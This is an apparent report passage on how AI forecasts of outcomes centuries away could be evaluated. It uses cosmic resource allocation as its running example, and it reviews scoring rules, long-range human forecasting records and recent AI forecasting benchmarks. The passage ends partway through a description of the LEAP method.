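# Judging AI forecasts of outcomes centuries or more away

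## What it takes to check a forecast, and why distant outcomes are different

Forecast evaluation means comparing predictions with what later happened. It works well for questions that are resolved within days or months, such as whether it will rain or who will win an election. There is no established method for evaluating forecasts of outcomes centuries away, which nobody alive today will see. Until recently hardly anyone needed such a method, because few decisions depended on how likely something was to happen in the year 3000. Some writers on advanced AI now expect such decisions. For example, people may ask AI systems how to divide the resources beyond Earth, and a sensible answer depends partly on what each option would lead to over centuries or longer.

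### Cosmic allocation

Cosmic allocation means deciding who gets to control or use resources beyond Earth, including other stars and galaxies. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that probes could reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars. They calculate that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. Probes at that speed could reach the ten closest star systems in around a decade, and most of the reachable galaxies in 30 billion years.

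The case for thinking about this now depends on AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI systems could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They consider such an "intelligence explosion" more likely than not this century, and think it may well begin within ten years. Interstellar probes could then follow soon after the first industry in space. Nobody can overtake a probe that left first at close to the speed of light, and they suspect that settled star systems would be easy to defend, for instance with a cloud of dust that destroys anything arriving at such speeds. If so, the initial division of star systems would be a case of lock-in, meaning that it would be very unlikely to be undone. The claim about defence is the weakest part of the argument, because MacAskill and Moorhouse know of no standard treatment of it and offer reasons for their view rather than a model. The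 people who currently negotiate space law don't seem to be preparing for any of this. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, presumes that these negotiators consider very rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years extremely unlikely.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an AI system could build a strong forecasting record on questions that people can verify, and that the resulting trust "could even generalise" to domains where verification is harder. That trust would give people a reason to consult an AI about distant outcomes. The AI Futures Project goes further in *AI 2040*, a scenario it presents as a recommendation and not a prediction. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises it, voters and politicians in the 2030s rely on AI forecasters as advisers. After 2040, superintelligent systems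 predict whatever is predictable and help governments plan the settlement of the stars, including what type of auction to use for galaxies. Strong AI forecasting at short range is no longer speculative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI has likely matched people with proven records in forecasting tournaments.

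Suppose an international body must choose between two rules. One, equal shares, gives every person the same claim on the resources beyond Earth. The other, first claim, lets whoever reaches a star system first keep it. The body consults an AI forecaster, meaning a language model, with or without search tools, that gives probabilities for future events. The body asks how likely it is, under each rule, that no single holder will control more than half the settled resources at any time in the next 1,000 years. The AI gives a probability of 0.6 under equal shares and 0.1 under first claim. This report calls these invented numbers the "thousand-year forecast", and the checks in the following chapters are useful only if they help us judge it.

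### How an ordinary forecast gets its score

According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), an event forecast requires a question with a resolution criterion and a resolution date, a probability based only on information available before that date, and later an outcome. A question resolves when its answer becomes known, and forecasts on it can then be scored. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which describes a test for AI forecasters, also requires each question to specify the source that will determine the answer. This prevents most later disputes. In a typical example from *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* by Merkle and Hartman (2018), forecasters estimated the probability of a substantial military conflict between China and North Korea during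 2014. They updated their estimates daily until a conflict began or the year ended.

The most common score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. Write 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, subtract the outcome from the stated probability, and square the result. The average over all questions is the forecaster's score, and lower is better. Here are four made-up forecasts:

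| Event | Stated probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| A bill passes by June | 0.7 | yes | 0.09 |
| A central bank cuts rates this month | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |
| A ceasefire collapses within a week | 0.2 | no | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.50, so the mean is 0.125. Someone who said 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. *ForecastBench* (2024), the benchmark used for the comparison with human forecasters above, treats that as the score of an uninformed forecast. Scores are mainly useful for comparing forecasters on the same questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise.

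Squaring the gap matters more than it may seem to. Suppose a forecaster really believes that an event has probability *q*, and states *p*. Its expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term on the right depends on what the forecaster states, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 from saying 0.7 and 0.30 from saying 1. Without the squaring, the forecaster would do better by claiming certainty, because the expected gap would be 0.30 instead of 0.42 for the honest answer. A scoring rule is called proper if a forecaster expects to do best by stating its real probability. This incentive depends on the forecaster expecting to be scored at some point.

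Calibration and discrimination both contribute to a good Brier score. Calibration is the match between probabilities and frequencies, so that things a forecaster calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A single forecast is not enough to judge either. Events given a 70% probability should fail to happen three times in ten, so one failure does not show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated.

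Ten forecasts are still too few to check calibration well. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 0.7 ten times will see between five and nine of the events happen about 92% of the time. An overconfident forecaster, whose "70%" events really happen half the time, will land in the same range about 62% of the time, so a result in that range does little to distinguish the two. With a hundred forecasts, the calibrated forecaster nearly always gets between 61 and 79, and the overconfident one reaches 61 only about one time in fifty. But those hundred forecasts test only one probability. Merkle and Hartman illustrate the usual procedure, which sorts forecasts into ten bins by probability. Putting a hundred forecasts in each bin would take about a thousand resolved questions, and more if the questions depend on one another, as ten questions about one election do.

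Calibration alone is also cheap. Suppose that 40 of 100 events happen, and compare three forecasters:

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Calibrated? | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the base rate | 0.4 on every question | yes | 0.24 |
| Informed | 0.7 on 50 questions, of which 35 happen; 0.1 on the other 50, of which 5 happen | yes | 0.15 |
| Informed but overconfident | 0.9 and 0.1 on the same two groups | no | 0.17 |

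The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which events to expect. Merkle and Hartman explain the differences between forecasters with a standard decomposition, in which the Brier score equals uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination. Uncertainty is the base-rate forecaster's score, 0.24 here. (Their figures would be twice as large, because they count the gaps for "yes" and "no" separately.) Discrimination lowers the informed forecaster's score by 0.09. It lowers the overconfident forecaster's score by the same amount, but miscalibration adds 0.02, leaving a score that is still comfortably better than the base-rate forecaster's.

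*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* raises a concern about that last case, because a decision that weighs a probability against drawbacks needs the probability itself to be right. In the allocation example, if the only aim were to avoid a dominant holder, the AI would only need to rank the two rules correctly. But if equal shares would also mean decades of negotiation, with some risk of war, it would matter a great deal whether the real difference in probability between the rules is 0.5 or 0.05.

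### What the thousand-year forecast lacks

Checking a forecast requires an outcome that is known in time to be useful. A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and learning its outcome, which for the thousand-year forecast is 1,000 years. If one holder passes the halfway mark in year 40, the question resolves "no" that year. A "yes" would have to wait until after year 1,000, because settlements could by then be up to 1,000 light years away, and news of who holds them could take another thousand years to reach Earth. An early "no" would let someone score the AI, but only after the allocation had happened, when it might be too late to undo. The survey by Xu and colleagues covers only predictions that people can verify against outcomes with an explicit scoring rule, which the thousand-year forecast would satisfy in about the year 3000.

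**Many trials.** Suppose no holder ever passed half. The AI's forecast of 0.6 would score 0.16, and a rival's forecast of 0.3 would score 0.49. That is some evidence for the AI, since it gave twice the probability to what happened. A person who had thought the two equally credible should now favour the AI by two to one, which is roughly how much one could learn about two weather forecasters from a single day of rain. But the weather forecasters can be tested again the next day, and there is only one history of space settlement.

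Distant outcomes also have no clear base rate. Merkle and Hartman note that the standard decomposition suits repeated events of the same kind, such as rain or no rain, and becomes hard to interpret when the questions have little in common. Colonial land grabs, privatisations and the division of the seabed all resemble cosmic allocation in some respects, so any base rate would depend largely on which of these we chose for comparison.

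Allocating space resources in stages would help a little, because it would produce more than one outcome to check. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critique of the *AI 2040* scenario, proposes dividing only the first 1,000 light years now and leaving each more distant shell to some later process. It also mentions the *AI 2040* team's idea of releasing 10% of resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. The rounds would still be far from independent, because the winners of the first would enter the second with more power. Under the percentage scheme, forecasters would also have to wait a century for the second outcome.

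**Results for the options not chosen.** Each of the AI's two numbers is a conditional forecast, the probability of an event given that people choose a certain option. If the world adopts equal shares, the 0.6 forecast may eventually be checked, but the 0.1 forecast never will be, because no one will live through a thousand years of first claim. The choice rested on the difference between the two numbers, which no one could measure even after waiting the full thousand years. Medical researchers get around the same problem by giving a drug to half of a large group of patients and comparing them with the rest. A choice made for the whole world leaves no control group, so a forecaster that understated the 0.1 would never be penalized.

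### Physics, institutions and values in one number

A probability such as 0.6 also doesn't show how many different kinds of claim went into it. Suppose the AI gave a probability of 0.8 that settled star systems are easy to defend. It then gave a probability of 0.7 that holdings stay dispersed for 1,000 years if the systems are easy to defend, and 0.2 if they are not. The overall probability that holdings stay dispersed is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60.

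The 0.8 is mostly a claim about physics and engineering, including how fast a probe can go, how much energy it needs, and what a dust cloud does to it. People can check parts of that claim today by calculation and experiment.

The 0.7 is a claim about institutions, and the evidence for it is different and much weaker. It depends, for instance, on whether people would keep their shares. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* compares tradable claims on space to voucher privatisation in post-Soviet Russia, where ordinary citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. It therefore favours banning the sale of shares. If that comparison is apt, "equal shares" is too vague a condition to forecast on, because a version that allows sales and one that forbids them could deserve very different probabilities.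 *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence at all, in which case neither rule might have any effect. An excellent record in orbital mechanics is very little evidence that an AI can judge either dispute well.

Some parts of a forecast could not be settled by any outcome. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent guard, which would keep a decisive advantage over the colony it travels with and enforce a short universal code. If the same guard guarded every star system, two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a single holder controls everything, so whoever writes the question has to define "control" before anyone can forecast it.

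Whether dispersed control is worth having is also a separate question. The nightwatchman proposal is a response to the fear that fully independent star systems could create astronomical suffering that their neighbours would be powerless to stop. Someone who gives that fear enough weight could accept both of the AI's numbers and still vote for first claim.

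## How accurate human forecasts have been over decades

Nobody can score a thousand-year forecast today, but we can check predictions that people made in the 1960s about the year 2000. A good record over decades would be some reason to take longer forecasts seriously, but there is little data. The longest horizon at which anyone seems to have scored a substantial set of human probability forecasts is 25 years, and the results depend heavily on the topic.

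### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how much to rely on its own long-range forecasts. He found a few systematic evaluations and commissioned another, but learned little from any of them.

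Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Precise forecasts can also be hard to score. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. Researchers commissioned by Muehlhauser found two sources for the true figure, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one counted people from age 15. This happened with a population count in a rich country after only 33 years. To score a forecast about who holds which star systems in 1,000 years, someone would need to maintain the relevant records for far longer.

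Old forecasts also rarely came with probabilities, so we usually can't tell how good they were. A forecaster who was right half the time did well if each forecast meant "50% likely", but badly if it meant "90% likely". Most exercises also lacked a simple rule for comparison, such as assuming that the current trend continues, so it is hard to know whether the questions were difficult. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the organisers of even the best-known exercises never went back to check the answers, which gave forecasters little reason to aim for accuracy. The thousand-year forecast would avoid some of these problems, since it consists of probabilities and someone could write the question carefully, but it would still lack a simple rule for comparison.

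Muehlhauser found somewhat better evidence in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, although most of its forecasts were for only one to six months ahead. An unpublished report from the project measured how well forecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in such tournaments, did substantially better than chance, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Muehlhauser considers this compatible with accuracy falling fairly slowly at longer horizons. But the measurements stop at about a year, and the change in accuracy over time partly reflects how people write questions. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline gets easier as the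 deadline approaches, because forecasters already know what happened in part of the period.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Tetlock had also asked a few questions about much longer periods as a side project, and the last of the 25-year deadlines passed in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

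Thirteen forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions, such as a new border between Russia and Ukraine or a breakaway from Sudan. Across the two years, 15 forecasters specialized in nuclear weapons or their spread, and nine of the 1997 group specialized in borders and secession. The rest were highly educated generalists.

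The table gives their mean Brier scores next to those of two simple rules. One rule is to predict that nothing will ever change. The other is to forecast change at the rate at which it actually happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic and horizon | Specialists | Others | "No change" | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
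| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The specialists did well on nuclear weapons. In 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. The two groups were about equally well calibrated, so nearly all of the specialists' advantage came from discrimination. When forecasts were above 50%, specialists were wrong 23% of the time and generalists 45%, so the specialists were not just predicting new nuclear powers more often.

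Specialist knowledge made no measurable difference to forecasts of border changes. Over 25 years, specialists gave a probability of 37% to the changes that happened, slightly less than the generalists' 41%, and both groups gave 14% to the changes that did not happen.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than they understand why states break up. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Proliferation specialists' forecasts suggest that this view was common among them. The explanation is a guess based on only two topics, but if it is right, it bears on the thousand-year forecast, which combines a claim about physics with a much less certain claim about institutions.

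Tetlock and colleagues estimate that the Brier score worsened by about 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons and 0.005 a year for borders. Some of this decline reflects harder questions rather than a loss of skill. More borders change in 25 years than in five, and an event with a probability of 23% is harder to predict than one with a probability of 10%. Comparing the forecasters with the true-frequency rule corrects for most of this added difficulty. On borders, their skill had largely faded within 25 years, since their error was a third lower than the rule's at five years but only about an eighth lower at 25. The nuclear specialists showed no such fading, as they did no better than the rule at five years but had half its error at 25.

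These results rest on very few events. The comparison between specialists and generalists treats 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate cases, but only ten ended in a "yes", and those ten come from India, Pakistan and North Korea. The forecasters worked fast, at about one country a minute, on a scale that moved in steps of 10%. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a chance of success, and they attribute whatever predictability they found to easy questions in a calm period of history.

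A question about nuclear war shows how much a good score can depend on that calm. In 1997 the forecasters also gave the probability of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. For ten years, the proliferation specialists said 5% and the others 13%. No nuclear weapon was used in combat by 2007, so the specialists scored better. Had one been used, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). Nobody knows whether the risk was low in those years or the world was lucky. For 100 years the two groups gave similar probabilities, 40% and 42%, so trusting the specialists more would barely have changed a reader's estimate for 2097.

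Tetlock and colleagues also extended their results beyond 25 years, by fitting the curve

Brier score after *t* years = 1 / (1 + (*t*/α)^(−β)),

where α and β are numbers chosen to match the data. On this curve, border forecasts are no better than saying 50% every time shortly after year 50, whereas the nuclear specialists still beat that strategy after 100 years. That is an easy strategy to beat when changes are rare. Someone who always said "no change" would beat it too, until a quarter of the countries had changed.

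The same curve is unreliable at 1,000 years. If we draw it through the nuclear specialists' scores at 5 and 25 years (0.02 and 0.05), it gives about 0.32 at 1,000 years. But those scores are rounded to two decimal places, and the rounding alone allows anything from 0.16, which is quite good, to 0.56, which is far worse than always saying 50%. The curve's shape is also doubtful at that distance, because it eventually approaches 1, the score of someone who is certain and wrong every time.

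### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Writers about the future have made predictions over longer periods, but without probabilities. Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* looks at three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that people who predict the distant future are usually wrong, so he asked a firm called Arb Research to check. He picked the three because they were famous for their fiction, and Arb scored only their nonfiction, so nobody had selected them for being right.

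Arb searched 475 files, covering about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. It marked each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous or a near miss, and rated how far it departed from what people expected at the time. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. These are the results for horizons of 30 years or more:

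| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ignoring ambiguous | Share right, counting ambiguous as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but he also expected ground vehicles to increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers to be all over Mars by about 1983. Only one of Heinlein's 17 difficult predictions with clear outcomes was right.

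Karnofsky finds Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad, and thinks the three did about as well as one would expect of thoughtful people who weren't trying very hard. Leech (2022), reporting on Arb's work in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, is slightly less favorable and calls the writers neither great nor terrible. A less charitable reader can judge the same predictions to be a poor record.

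Much of the disagreement comes from the grading. Karnofsky leaves out ambiguous cases and near misses, but near misses should count as wrong. The last column of the table is too harsh because some of those cases are unclear, so the fair figure is probably somewhere between that column's and Karnofsky's. Grading also depends on what counts as a prediction. Arb's scorers marked as right a statement that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well" be fully used, though it is hard to see what could have made that wrong. The choice of standard can change the result greatly. On one list of predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, 86% were right by a sympathetic count and 7% by a strict one.

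People also disagree about what a forecaster should get credit for. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a well-known book of forecasts, and a later evaluation judged about 45% of them accurate. If they were 90% sure of each forecast, which is one reading of the book, they were badly overconfident. Karnofsky accepts that past futurists were overconfident, but he cares more about whether they could say anything surprising that had a reasonable chance of being right. Forecasts that meet this standard may be enough to justify taking a possibility seriously, but they would not help a body that has to choose between two rules by comparing probabilities.

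A hit rate of 45% also has no clear baseline, because guessing would get about half of yes-or-no questions right but almost no detailed predictions of inventions. Karnofsky acknowledges that he has no quantitative benchmark, and that judging the difficulty of the predictions is partly a matter of taste.

### Statistical forecasts of up to 50 years

Economic statistics allow a cleaner test, because a formula can produce forecasts from old data without hindsight. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used 136 series of about 150 years each, including growth, inflation and interest rates in up to 18 countries. They gave six simple models the first 48 years of a series and used each model to predict the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. Then they moved forward a year and repeated the process until the data ran out.

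Each model produced a range that should contain the true average 68% of the time. For series that tend to return to a normal level, such as economic growth, one of the best models predicts that next year's value will move part of the way back towards that level. For series that drift, such as interest rates, the best model treats changes as random, so the latest value is the best guess. The table shows how often the ranges contained the true average in the median series, with the range for the middle half of the series in brackets.

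| Horizon | Returning series | Drifting series |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 70% (61–80%) | 70% (58–77%) |
| 25 years | 66% (53–78%) | 72% (39–84%) |
| 50 years | 54% (28–80%) | 78% (44–89%) |

Lunsford and West consider these models reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, but they found none that was well calibrated at 50 years. These results are better than one might have expected from formulas that don't account for wars or central banks.

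However, vague forecasts can also be well calibrated in this test. When Lunsford and West applied the random-change model to the returning series, its 50-year ranges contained the true value every time in the median series, but they were 24 times as wide as the simplest model's. An AI that gave very wide ranges for everything in the distant future would likewise rarely be wrong, but its forecasts would be useless for choosing between two rules.

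The failure at 50 years is also less conclusive than it looks, because most of the 50-year periods overlap. Each series has room for at most two that don't, such as 1919–1968 and 1971–2020. If those two periods were independent, a perfectly calibrated model, which should be right 68% of the time, would have a 46% chance of being right in both, a 44% chance of being right in one, and a 10% chance of being wrong in both. Its measured success rate could therefore never be 68%. The overlapping periods and the other countries add some information, although the same wars and depressions hit most of the countries at once. Even with 150 years of data, it is hard to tell a good 50-year forecaster from a bad one.

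### Why distant questions can look easier

Forecasting websites have far more data than any of these studies, though at shorter horizons, and some of it seems to show that people predict the distant future better than the near future. Charles Dillon, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a hobbyist site. The mean Brier score was 0.162 for horizons under a year and 0.140 for horizons over five years. On Metaculus, which has stricter rules for writing questions, the crowd's scores got slightly worse with distance, from 0.151 for horizons under a year to 0.169 for the longest horizons.

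The likely explanation is that people ask different questions about the distant future. Suppose a forecaster gives the eventual winner of a close election a 50% chance a year before the vote and a 60% chance a month before it. The same forecaster gives a crewed Mars landing within six years a 20% chance, then lowers this to 10% with a year left, and no landing happens. The Brier scores are 0.25 and then 0.16 for the election, and 0.04 and then 0.01 for Mars. Both forecasts improved as the date approached, but the six-year forecast still scored better, at 0.04, than the three made within a year of the outcome, which averaged 0.14. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

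niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, found the same pattern in the real data. On PredictionBook, questions with longer horizons received slightly better scores overall, but forecasts on any one question generally improved as its date approached. niplav suspects that people's long-range questions tend to be about things like population and climate, which change slowly, and their short-range questions about things like elections and markets. This doesn't have to continue at longer horizons. Something that barely moves in ten years may be close to random over a century.

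niplav also tried to estimate the horizon at which forecasts become no better than chance. The answers ranged from less than a day to about 10²¹ years, depending on the curve and on how niplav grouped the forecasts. (The universe is about 10¹⁰ years old.) So we shouldn't expect to learn the limits of foresight by extending a line through data like these.

Counting only the questions that have already resolved also distorts the score. Suppose an AI made a hundred forecasts like the thousand-year forecast, each giving a 60% chance that no single holder would ever dominate a different settled region. After a century, the only resolved questions would be those where someone had already come to dominate. All of them would count against the AI, even if it was perfectly calibrated. Scoring the AI fairly would require waiting the full thousand years, or at least counting the regions that were still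 divided.

Long-range forecasts have not consistently erred in one direction. Rethink Priorities found that the events people asked about happened less often than forecasters expected, and that the gap tended to grow with the horizon. A rough correction for forecasts over five years would turn 60% into about 41%. But over 25 years, the forecasters of 1988 and 1997 put the average chance of a new nuclear power 6 percentage points too high and that of a border change 3 points too low. Without knowing which of these cases the thousand-year forecast resembles, we can't say whether to move it up or down.

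### How many independent cases there are

Twenty-five years is a fortieth of the length of the thousand-year forecast, and the evidence at that distance comes from a single stretch of history, since the 25-year periods that began in 1988 and 1997 overlap by 16 years. The three new nuclear powers are closer to two cases, because Pakistan's tests followed India's within the same year. Of the nine border changes, three involved Ethiopia, two involved Serbia, three were between former Soviet republics, and one was in Sudan. Together, the nuclear cases and border changes amount to perhaps six separate developments. The many countries where nothing happened are also evidence, but the same calm period may partly explain all of them. Even with those countries included, the record is far short of the thousand or so questions that a full check of calibration needs.

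Some forecasts with probabilities cover longer periods. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked for probabilities out to 2100, and planners of nuclear waste sites have considered the next 10,000 years. None of these forecasts has yet resolved at its full horizon. The 50-year probabilities of nuclear war from the 1997 forecasts reach their horizon in 2047. Because all 34 forecasters were predicting the same outcome, the result will add only one case to the 50-year record.

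## Whether accuracy over weeks and months carries over to centuries

The record of human forecasts over decades rests on perhaps six separate developments. AI forecasters have answered thousands of questions that have since resolved, but nearly all had horizons of weeks or months. A body that consulted an AI about cosmic allocation would have to assume that accuracy over weeks is evidence of accuracy over 1,000 years. There is some evidence that forecasting skill transfers from one kind of question to another, and good evidence that it sometimes doesn't. Even a perfect short-range record would not settle whether accuracy carries over to centuries, for a statistical reason that two simple examples illustrate.

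### How good AI forecasters are, and at what range

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, has dataset questions and market questions. Dataset questions come from templates applied to public data series, such as share prices and interest rates. Market questions come from forecasting websites and from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. In July 2026 the top AI system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster forecast. The institute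 thinks the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a separate comparison called FutureEval, in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions over a season of a few months. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance. For a yes-or-no question that comes out "yes", the score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), so a lead of 0.26 points is like saying 60.2% instead of 60%. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by 20 points, which is like saying 73% instead of 60%.

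The best human forecasters still have a slight edge as individuals, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Combining more bots doesn't help much, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points.

People who follow the field have changed their minds quickly. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) calls the two close and notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus contest that August. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considered AI equal to or better than top humans on traditional forecasting questions. He thinks the open problem is how this success declines on other kinds of question. He lists conditional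 forecasts first, and both halves of the thousand-year forecast are conditional.

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts made by superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity. It has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are good. According to its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the benchmark includes horizons from a week to ten years, but only a fraction of the questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. The superforecasters answered only once, in mid-2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute statistically adjusts for difficulty to compare the two. *Not So Fast*, also from Good Judgment, adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although they do better in teams. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and in July it planned a new human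 round for autumn 2026.

More attempts also make a lucky win more likely. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports one forecaster's worry that, with several AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. This happened on a small scale in spring 2026. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a provisional leaderboard in March, but by mid-April only one still did.

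None of this makes it likely that AI forecasters are bad at short range. The Metaculus comparison uses fresh human forecasts each season, and it also shows rough parity. The objection about horizons is more serious here, and better AI systems can't remove it. The superforecasters gave their answers in July 2024, so by December 2026 nobody could have compared them with AI on a horizon longer than about two and a half years, which is about 1/400 of the horizon of the thousand-year forecast.

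### Forecasting with a price to start from

For market questions, ForecastBench usually shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. When its organisers tested GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, the model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of its 122 answers matched the price exactly. A forecaster can get a decent score by copying the market price, without knowing anything about the subject.

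Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how much the price is worth, using 423,396 forecasts on market questions that had resolved. Scores are on a scale where always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
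| Median superforecaster forecast | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw. After a correction for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest, and both would count as better than the price if we tested only those two. The superforecasters also saw the price, so their result is no reason to rank people above AI.

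Nobody trades contracts on who will control the stars in the year 3000, so an AI making a thousand-year forecast would have no market price to use. On this benchmark, the baseline models without a price scored 51.5, little better than a coin flip. They also lacked the leading systems' search tools, so that score is probably far too low an estimate for a good AI forecaster working alone. But 76.6 is too high an estimate, because it partly reflects the traders' work.

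About half of the market questions also had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Traders already considered these questions nearly settled, unlike the question in the thousand-year forecast.

### What happens as the horizon lengthens

A good way to test whether accuracy carries over is to ask one AI questions at many horizons and see how quickly its advantage over a simple alternative fades. Two studies have done something like this, but only to a limited extent.

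*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which models forecast the same event at several times before it resolves. The study used 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi. Brier scores improved for both the models and the market price as the outcome approached. Several leading models scored better than the market far in advance, but the market overtook them in the last hours because traders reacted to news faster.

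Averaged over all horizons except the last three hours, the best model had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. So the models' advantage was at the longer horizons, which is mildly encouraging. Yang and colleagues think it comes from the models' ability to combine broad knowledge when little specific news is available, and that ability would also be useful for distant questions. However, 76% of the events were in sports, where even the longer horizons are short. The models could also see the market price, so they only had to improve on it. And a price set long before an event may be easy to beat simply because few people have traded yet.

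The other study, *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It compared two methods of turning the same evidence into a forecast. In the ordinary method, a model reads all the evidence at once and gives an answer with a probability. In the LEAP method, the model judges separately how strongly each piece of evidence supports each possible outcome. A formula based on Bayes' rule then combines these judgments with a starting probability. For example, an event might have a starting probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Two independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it is not, would raise the odds to 9 to 9, or 50%.

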